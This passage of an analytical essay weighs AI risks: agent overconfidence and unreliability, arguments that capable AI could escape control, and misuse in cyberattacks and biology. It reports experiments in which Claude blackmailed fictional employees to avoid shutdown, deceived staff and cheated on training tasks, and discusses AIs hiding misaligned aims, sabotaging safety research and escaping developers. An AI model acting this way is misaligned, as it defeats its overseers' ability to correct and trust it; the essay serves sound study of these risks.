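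Some apparent overconfidence comes from mistakes in the tests. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence but the key is wrong, the test counts it as overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, calibration improved markedly. With so few tasks, small differences between models may be due to chance.

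Discrimination has improved less than calibration. It was generally better in recent models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it had not improved noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the answers with the lowest confidence helped no more than setting aside answers at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it helped modestly. A company could therefore know quite accurately that its agent fails on one task in five and still not know which tasks to check.

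These results concern what a model reports about itself when asked. A separate program trained to spot failures, or a method that uses the model's internals, might do better. The researchers chose self-reports because most customers of the leading companies cannot see those internals and lack the data to train such a program.

### Reliability across repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made some of the agents' tools fail. Their measure of reliability covers consistency between runs, robustness to such changes, and predictability, which combines calibration and discrimination. They found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on the more open-ended GAIA.

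The two bookkeeping programs have the same 80% average success rate, but their results differ when each attempts every invoice five times. The program that fails only on foreign invoices gets the same 80% right each time. The program with a one-in-five chance of failing on any invoice gets 99.97% of them right at least once but only 33% right all five times (0.8⁵). Researchers call these measures pass@5 (at least one success) and pass^5 (success every time). Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a substantial gap between the two kinds of measure for every model.

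The researchers' measure of consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. *New Paper*, the researchers' summary of their first version, reports scores from 30% to 75%. They have since acknowledged that the first version misstated the calculation, so the range is best treated as provisional. The later version still describes consistency as low across all models.

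Much of this variation remained even after the researchers turned off the randomness in how a model picks its words, which only some models allow. Tiny differences in how computers round numbers and divide up work can still lead an agent to act differently. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task.

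Agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error. Many did worse when researchers rewrote a request as a hurried person might, with abbreviations and missing words, without changing its meaning. This is worrying for anyone who tests an agent with carefully written instructions and then releases it to the public.

The claim that reliability has hardly improved depends partly on how the researchers combined their measures. Their overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Scores for coping with technical faults were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. The overall score also leaves out how often agents broke rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. The researchers left this out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time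 and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. But a reader who cares most about broken rules could reasonably take a more hopeful view of the results.

The study is also limited to two kinds of work, with only one software framework for running the agents on each. An AI model judged whether the agents had broken the rules, and it can make mistakes.

### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

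Reliability also limits the length of the tasks people can safely give an agent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon" by comparing its success rate on tasks with how long they take a skilled person. In its March 2025 study, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 15 minutes.

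Newer models manage far longer tasks at both levels, but an 80% success rate would still be very poor for a payroll system. METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and extrapolating the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the model would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of less than a minute. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. METR also cautions that its tasks are mostly software work with clear goals and automatic scoring, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person an hour.

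Arithmetic gives one reason why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and that any failure ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, it will fail on nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would need about 99.9% success on each step.

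This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. People often make mistakes in long projects and still finish them because they notice and correct them. If the agent finds and fixes nine in ten of its errors before they do any damage, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Better error correction can therefore let an agent handle longer tasks even if it makes mistakes just as often.

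The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong, while one that reads them correctly may get nearly everything right. When errors cluster like this, more tasks succeed than the simple calculation suggests, but the failed tasks go wrong at more steps. The agent is also less likely to notice these failures, because each later step fits the original misreading.

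An agent can correct a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can reverse it. Noticing is difficult if the agent is no less confident when it is wrong. Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. A programmer can undo a bad edit, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database or sent a payment abroad may be unable to recover anything, even if it notices a minute later.

### Overconfident systems and trusting users

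A system's overconfidence and its users' misplaced trust are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. A well-calibrated system might label a legal citation 60% likely to be correct, and a lawyer in a hurry might file the brief anyway. A badly overconfident system does little harm in an office where people check everything it produces.

Most chatbot answers do not include a numerical confidence estimate, and people also judge confidence by how an answer is written. A detailed, fluent answer sounds as if someone has checked the facts. Kalai and colleagues note that a bluff is often specific, giving a date such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". A user can take such an answer as certain even though it includes no statement of confidence.

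As a system improves, its users may trust it more and check it less, which can cancel the benefit of the improvement. Imagine a program that drafts 1,000 contracts, 100 of which contain an error. Because errors are common, a lawyer reads every contract and catches 95 of them, leaving 5. A better version makes only 10 errors, but the lawyer, who now rarely finds one, reads one contract in five and catches 2. That leaves 8 errors, more than before, even though the program makes a tenth as many. A careful firm would avoid the problem by keeping up its checks, but the lawyer's behaviour isn't foolish, because reading hundreds of correct contracts to find a few errors is tedious and expensive.

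General warnings do not solve this, because people can know that chatbots make things up and still not know whether a particular answer is made up. People already worry about unreliability, which was the most common concern about AI in a global Anthropic study of over 80,000 people cited by Rabanser and colleagues.

As with opacity, the danger is greatest where a system acts without a human check. Companies may remove that check to save money or because the agent works too fast for anyone to follow. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their faults because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a helpful assistant when someone reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues would not accept it acting alone.

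### Whether more capable systems would correct themselves

Many people who fear loss of control think overconfidence is a minor problem. They argue that an AI system capable enough to threaten the world would have to succeed at long and difficult projects, which requires learning from failed predictions. Such a system would learn to correct its overconfidence after a few confident mistakes. The correction even seems easy, since the system could lower all its confidence figures.

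They add that overconfidence would get in the way of the system's own plans. An overconfident AI researcher would keep pursuing ideas that don't work. A misaligned system that overestimated its abilities might try to escape human control too early and fail, which would at least warn people about the danger. On this argument, only weak systems are badly overconfident, and weak systems cannot do the worst kinds of harm.

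Lowering every confidence figure by the same amount works only if the system is equally overconfident on every subject. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence both when it predicts whether a piece of code will run and when it predicts whether a new AI design is safe. It is right 90% of the time about the code but only 50% of the time about the designs. If it makes equal numbers of each prediction, it is right 70% of the time overall, so it lowers all its figures to 70%. It is now 20 points underconfident about code and still 20 points overconfident about safety. To correct this, it must measure its accuracy on each subject separately, which requires finding out how its safety predictions turned out.

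This kind of feedback is scarcest for new, high-stakes decisions. Code either runs or fails within seconds, so a system can learn from thousands of results a day. Nobody has thousands of results from handing a power grid to an AI system, or from letting one design the safeguards on its more powerful successor. Suppose a system claims 99% confidence in such decisions but is right 90% of the time. If it makes five of them independently, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five go well. That perfect record would give both the system and its owners more reason to trust it with a sixth.

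Those who dismiss the problem can answer that poor judgement about unfamiliar subjects is narrower than the general overconfidence they had in mind. A good scientist who moves to a new field can become more cautious without failing there repeatedly, because she knows from earlier work that people misjudge what they haven't studied. A system capable of original research should be able to draw the same lesson. This answer is reasonable, and it makes permanent overconfidence in a very intelligent system implausible.

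It helps less with the first systems that people trust with dangerous work. These systems only have to seem good enough for a company to give them the job. They need not be more intelligent than people in every way or have a hostile aim. Many successful people are not especially well calibrated, which suggests that an agent can be highly effective and still misjudge its limits. Training could also encourage this misjudgement. If a developer rewards every step in a successful attempt, including reckless ones that happened to work, the model may learn to treat its own decisions as sound. Developers also do not always fix problems that are easy to fix.

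The evidence so far partly supports each side. Calibration has improved as models have become more capable, which fits the objection. But on open-ended tasks, models have hardly improved over the same period at telling their successes from their failures. Making a model more useful can also damage its calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers.

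Rabanser and colleagues reply to the related objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could safely claim complete certainty. But no current model is close to that on realistic tasks, and people keep giving better models harder work. A system could therefore become much more intelligent and still make mistakes at the edge of its ability, where fewer people can check its work.

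Greater capability will probably fix overconfidence where results come quickly and someone uses them to correct the system. There is much less reason to expect this for rare decisions whose results arrive late or cannot be reversed. Using interpretability tools to scan for deception might not help either, because a system that sincerely but mistakenly reports that its successor is safe is not deceiving anyone.

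## The case that the danger lies in capable systems escaping human control

An overconfident system does harm because it is worse at its job than people think. People who fear loss of control worry more about a system that is extremely good at its job and pursues an aim nobody meant to give it. Such a system would be dangerous if it treated people's attempts to stop it as an obstacle, even if it hated no one.

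In a 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrates this danger with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could then play no more games. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources that would help it play. Omohundro thought that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would develop such tendencies, whatever its goal. The paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), describes them as present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility that careful designers could prevent them.

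The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea more precise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, in which case greater intelligence would not by itself make a system kind. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these help with almost any final goal. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal may not limit an agent's use of resources. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking did not interfere with anything else it valued.

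With two further claims, about training and about power, these ideas give the classic argument:

1. Companies will build AI agents that can plan and act over long periods, because such agents are useful.
2. An agent with almost any long-term aim has reason to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down.
3. Training does not reliably give an agent the aims its developers intended, so some agents will have aims that conflict with people's.
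4. Such an agent has reason to hide the conflict until people can no longer stop it.
5. An agent much more capable than people would succeed.

On this view, too, a misaligned system would surprise its developers, but more by how it acted than by what it tried to get, which the argument makes roughly predictable. Bostrom warns that a superintelligent agent could devise plans that do not readily occur to people, perhaps even using undiscovered physics.

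### Unintended aims

Other simple systems, like the agent that ignored the moved coin, have learned the wrong aim. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives several examples, although Thorstad criticises the argument. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

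Developers train AI systems on their behaviour, but different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an AI customer service agent earns a reward whenever a supervisor rates its answer highly. It might learn to help customers, or to get high ratings by any available means. As long as the supervisor checks carefully, both aims lead to the same answers, so the ratings cannot distinguish them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that behaviour leaves much about a goal undetermined, and concludes that AI systems will by default pursue unintended goals. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a detailed scenario of AI development, is less definite. It lists several goals that training might produce, including the ones developers intended, a distorted version of them, and reward for its own sake.

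Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the strongest current version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with methods like today's. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* explains, partly by comparison with evolution, why an AI trained to be helpful would turn out to want the wrong things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and because sweet foods were usually rich in energy, it produced people who like sweetness. Some of them now drink diet soda, which has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI systems with similarly strange preferences, which might go unnoticed until a system had the power to satisfy them in new ways.

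The comparison may be misleading, because natural selection had no plan. Dog breeders do, and they have produced friendly dogs by choosing the friendliest animals over many generations. AI developers resemble breeders in that they decide what to reward and can try again when they dislike the result. But breeders choose dogs for a life much like the one the dogs already lead, and a dog has no reason to fake friendliness until it is strong enough to escape human control, whereas an AI system might.

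*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats the worry about alien preferences as serious but less pressing for AI systems of intermediate capability, because people do not need to give such systems long-term aims that would remain safe however hard the systems pursued them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on opacity as well as capability, because nobody can yet reliably check what aims training has produced. If developers could, they would find the strange preferences before release and could retrain or scrap the model. People could still lose control of a fully transparent system, but only if somebody ignored the evidence. A developer who found a bad aim might not know how to remove it, or might release the model anyway to keep up with competitors.

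### From useful power to catastrophe

An agent can find power useful and still not seize it. Thorstad, a philosopher, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To conclude that AI will cause a catastrophe, one has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity, and would find this an acceptable consequence. Showing that a system is misaligned is not enough, because a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous.

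Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a class of simple models, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, shutting down comes first in one case in ten, so the agent would keep running 90% of the time.

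Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the outcomes. If engineers replaced the shutdown outcome with a "Dreamland" of 91 harmless ones, in each of which the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way, then by the same reasoning the agent would choose Dreamland 91% of the time, and the danger would be easy to fix. One could reply that a sensible agent would value every version of sheep-counting about equally, however many there were. But then we cannot infer much from the number of outcomes in the case of ordinary shutdown either, because an agent acts on the aims it has rather than on an average of the aims it might have had.

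The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gets a mixed result from a similar approach. He finds that even randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards keeping those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance. But Thorstad notes that Gallow doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since the agent might then have fewer others to interact with.

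Thorstad also argues that modern models understand morality too well to make crude mistakes about their instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that people no longer have to spell out every exception in an instruction. It is weaker evidence about a model's aims, because a misaligned system that understood morality could give the same answer, and Thorstad accepts that misaligned goals may be hard to detect.

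His criticism undermines the claim that almost any aim leads to catastrophe. Training may still give some systems dangerous aims, and how likely that is depends on facts about training that a theorem cannot establish.

### Why the risk grows with capability

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect the risk to grow. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned.

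Redwood thinks more capable systems are more likely to become seriously misaligned, strategically deceiving their developers and working against them, without anyone noticing or correcting it. It expects this danger to grow as models get better at reasoning that they do not write down, and as developers rely more on rewarding models for success at long tasks. Developers may also adopt designs in which models pass their thoughts forward as numbers instead of words, which would increase the danger further.

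People also give more capable systems more work and more access, and check less of what they do.

Finally, a more capable system has a better chance of succeeding if it turns against its developer. It might sabotage safety research while appearing to do its job, or escape to computers outside the developer's control. After escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity to take over, which Redwood considers difficult in itself.

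Together, these changes can raise the total risk much more than any one of them would alone. Suppose the chance of serious misalignment doubles, the number of opportunities to do harm triples, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises fivefold. If the risk was small at first, it would now be about 30 times as high.

Redwood roughly estimates that the risk from AI systems that make AI research and development three times as fast is as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5% for systems that make the work ten times as fast, and 25% for systems just capable enough to automate it completely. These figures describe "basically unmitigated" risk, where the company takes precautions that are useful for other reasons but makes no special effort against serious misalignment that is not obvious. The first figure also assumes that the systems have roughly the abilities,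 design and access that the writer considers most likely. The writer calls all three numbers very uncertain guesses, and the 25% is not a prediction of how likely an AI takeover is.

Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become plausible (a chance above 5%) well before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. If so, there would be a period when a system might be misaligned but could not yet do the worst damage. Such a period is less likely if models keep reasoning in readable text, because serious misalignment might then become plausible only once systems were already very capable and had wide access. But readable reasoning would also make the overall risk substantially lower, so it matters that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests.

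### Amodei's middle position

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects both the classic argument and the view that there is nothing to worry about. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the important question is whether it would choose to.

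Amodei rejects the claim that AI could not escape human control because developers train it to do what people ask. He points out that models have already shown obsessions, flattery, deception and cheating that nobody wanted. But he denies that training will inevitably produce a drive for power. He thinks people who believe this have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that they picture a model that pursues one narrow goal and works out all its methods from that goal. According to Anthropic's research, models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among these characters, and it can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

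He finds a more modest argument convincing. Models are unpredictable, in the sense that they surprise their developers, and they develop odd behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model trained on many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel too. Another might decide that humanity deserves extinction for killing animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. A model could do enormous harm in any of these ways without reasoning that power is useful for nearly every goal.

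Amodei argues that the danger comes from unpredictability and capability together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a series of models develops 1,000 odd behaviours. One in 50 is coherent and persistent, and one in 20 of those is destructive, so one behaviour is dangerous. If later models can follow a plan for longer, so that one in ten odd behaviours is coherent and persistent, five will be dangerous, even though the total is still 1,000. Each can also do more damage, because a more capable model is better at carrying it out. Better training could reduce the number of odd behaviours. The argument also depends on whether capable systems go wrong in a consistent direction, since behaviour that changes at random from run to run is unlikely to add up to a plan.

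In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would lead to the same result as one with a single goal, and that people use the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips because it is simpler. Mowshowitz adds that power would be useful even to a system that tried to be virtuous or followed moral rules. He expects the humanlike complexity of current models to disappear as their limitations do, leaving systems that in effect act optimally. He also thinks Amodei's conclusion, that things could go wrong, is far too weak.

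Mowshowitz is right about the number of goals. But Amodei also says that training can teach methods, and a system with a hundred goals is safer if it also has a firm habit of asking permission. The main disagreement is whether such habits would last as systems became more capable. Mowshowitz's evidence is that people shed their quirks when they become advanced enough in a particular field. That is often true within the field, but a chess champion does not usually shed his quirks in the rest of his life.

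### Evidence from experiments

Laboratory experiments give these fears some support. Amodei reports that Claude deceived and undermined Anthropic's staff after researchers gave it training data suggesting that the company was evil. When researchers told Claude they would shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and leading models from other developers often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it able to. It cheated and then became destructive in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved this by telling the model to cheat and explaining that doing so would help the researchers understand the tasks.

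Critics say that such experiments are artificial because researchers set up a situation in which misbehaviour is the obvious next move, then treat the result as surprising. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. This answers the criticism well for the cheating result but less well for the blackmail result.

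Newer evidence on blackmail partly supports both sides. In the Jacobian lens experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail after researchers suppressed its internal signs that the scenario was fake, but only in 7% of runs. Such a low rate does not seem to reflect a drive that nearly every capable agent would have.

The experiments fit Amodei's account better than Omohundro's. A model that takes on the character of a bad person is not working out that power would help it reach its goals. A model that blackmails someone to avoid shutdown might be protecting its goals, but it might also be imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine does the same. The difference matters to developers because they can change the training data if stories are the cause, whereas a motive that follows from almost any goal would be much harder to remove.

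### Whether capable agents must be relentless

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) doubts that useful AI systems must be goal-directed in the dangerous sense of always doing whatever would best serve their aim. A thermostat like that might build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, but an ordinary thermostat also keeps rooms warm. Grace suggests that many possible systems lie between these two, making some result much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it. For instance, a machine might tidy a house by following a huge set of if-then rules. Customers may prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unexpected methods.

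Grace adds that a plan to take over the world makes sense only for an agent that cares enough about the distant future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend that time raising money for better chess lessons.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that her objections either already have answers or don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Their reasoning requires only that a system fairly reliably brings about some result, however it works inside. Familiar methods may be enough to drive a car across town, but a goal nobody can yet achieve, such as preventing all disease, requires a new method, and many new methods involve gaining resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. Once one party uses AI to win elections, the other needs an AI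 that can beat it.

Since 2022, companies have put great effort into agents that work alone on long tasks, which counts against Grace's suggestion that customers might mostly want passive tools. Her point about relentlessness is stronger, because an agent can find a new way to do its job and still stop when its user tells it to.

Grace also doubts that intelligence alone brings power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because most of a person's power comes from society. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could suddenly take over. The argument is weaker against a takeover by millions of copies working together, and Grace's best guess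 is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating.

### Whether early systems would fail first

Another reason for optimism is that an AI system would take over only if it were both willing and able to. People are safe if developers learn to build AI that does not want to take over before they build AI that could. In the meantime, a system that wants power but lacks the ability would probably try and fail, and its failure would alert people to the danger.

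People who expect an early AI takeover attempt to fail point out that all complex software has bugs and all people have blind spots. Early general AI would probably have flaws too, especially at tasks far from its training, such as taking over the world. A takeover would also involve several difficult steps, and some would require experiments that people might notice. If there were five independent steps and the system had an 80% chance of completing each, it would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It also couldn't safely wait until it was better prepared, because a more capable AI with different aims might appear first.

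One reply is that AI systems will get plenty of relevant practice. Companies will want AI that can run a multinational business, which requires planning, persuasion, computer security and managing large organisations. A cautious system might also decide that waiting was less risky than acting early, and then nobody would get a warning. Amodei doubts that people can count on well-behaved AI systems to stop a dangerous one, because developers share many training methods and their systems may go wrong in the same way.

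Another reply is that the danger does not end when one system fails to take over, because people will keep building more capable ones. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of taking over. After 50 generations, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The optimists answer that people learn from failed attempts. If better safeguards halved the chance with each generation, the total would stay below 2% however many generations followed (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether safeguards will improve faster than AI systems' ability to get round them. That depends on whether people notice the warnings and are willing to act on them, and the incidents of 2026 provide some early evidence about both.

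## The case that the danger lies in misuse

If researchers solved opacity, overconfidence and misalignment, they could build an AI system whose workings anyone could inspect and whose stated confidence always matched how often it was right. It would have no aims of its own and would do exactly what its user told it. Nobody would need to fear that it would make a strange mistake or resist being switched off.

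A hospital could safely let a reliable, well-calibrated AI system manage its patient records, but the same qualities would help a blackmailer use the system to steal those records. Suppose, for illustration, that his attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If the system succeeds at each step 90% of the time, the attack works 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it works 82% of the time. Good calibration would also spare him from checking every result himself.

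In the formula for expected harm, greater reliability raises q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It probably also raises A, the number of attempts, since more people will try something that works. Research that makes AI more reliable can therefore reduce accidents and increase crime.

The obvious remedy for misuse is a system that refuses harmful requests, which offers some protection against a criminal who rents it. But the developer decides what the system refuses, so it still obeys the developer and offers no protection against an owner who wants to misuse it.

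### Small groups and powerful institutions

Amodei separates misuse by individuals or small groups who want to cause destruction from misuse by governments or companies that want power. He argues that few individuals have had both the wish and the ability to kill on a large scale. People who could make a biological weapon tend to be highly trained and have careers to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill or discipline. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had skilled members, killed only 14 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

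In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 1,000 would like to cause mass death and one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If skill and motive are unrelated, the country has on average 0.1 people with both. If AI gives the skill to one person in 100, that average rises to ten, even though nobody has become more malicious.

Governments already have skilled staff, but can't always count on them to obey. Amodei points out that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how cruel people will be. An obedient AI system would remove those limits. It could read a whole population's messages and list the government's critics, or control a fleet of armed drones. He thinks this kind of misuse is probably more worrying than misuse by small groups. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, but also warns that democratic governments could turn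 such weapons on their own citizens.

There is less evidence about the use of AI to seize power than about its use in crime, because a government that runs its own models doesn't have to tell anyone what it does with them. But some states use commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included state propaganda institutions, and some had built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

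### Evidence from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence on misuse, because attackers already use AI and because researchers can safely test models on simulated networks.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

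The case also supports the thought experiment. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A model that made fewer mistakes and reported its uncertainty accurately would have been more useful to the attackers.

Anthropic investigated the misuse of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check its estimate of how much work Claude did. But its later findings point to the same conclusion. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users no longer stood out for their technical skill, but for how well they organised AI systems to carry out an attack.

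By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the method from the espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Individuals could attack many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken a skilled team. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it. None of the cyberattacks used Anthropic's most capable models.

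Controlled tests measure ability more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs models to break into them. One range requires a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

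A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. AISI's larger collection of shorter tasks gives a better measure of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. AISI said it was unclear whether progress had become permanently faster, partly because only six of its tasks take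 an expert eight hours or more.

These early networks were easy targets because no one was defending them and the models began with access to the network. In December 2026 AISI published results from a tougher range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research and contains no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

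AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models' ability is growing rapidly, but much weaker evidence about how an attack on a company with a good security team would turn out.

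### Evidence from biology

Cyberattacks rarely kill people. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a single attack could kill millions. Nobody can test that danger directly, so researchers have studied whether AI helps beginners do related laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI models. AI did not appear to help on the main outcome, with 5.2% of the group that had it succeeding, compared with 6.6% of the group that did not.

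But if the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, numbers that small are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial does not support that claim, but it was too small to rule out a doubling.

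The trial's models also date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. By October 2026, no comparable trial with newer models seems to have appeared. The result is useful evidence that 2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it does not show whether a current model would.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial's results, because an expert team can use advice that a beginner would not know how to follow.

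Some people have tried to use AI in this way. In September 2026, as WDBO reported, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. It's hard to tell how many of the blocked attempts would have succeeded.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears is about motive. Most people who commit mass murder may not have the patience for months of laboratory work, even with a good teacher. They might also dislike a weapon that could infect them and wouldn't let them choose their victims. But he considers this weak protection, because motives can change and one person or group would be enough. Some killers have also been patient, such as the hijackers of September 2001, who spent a long time preparing their attack.

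### Evidence on persuasion

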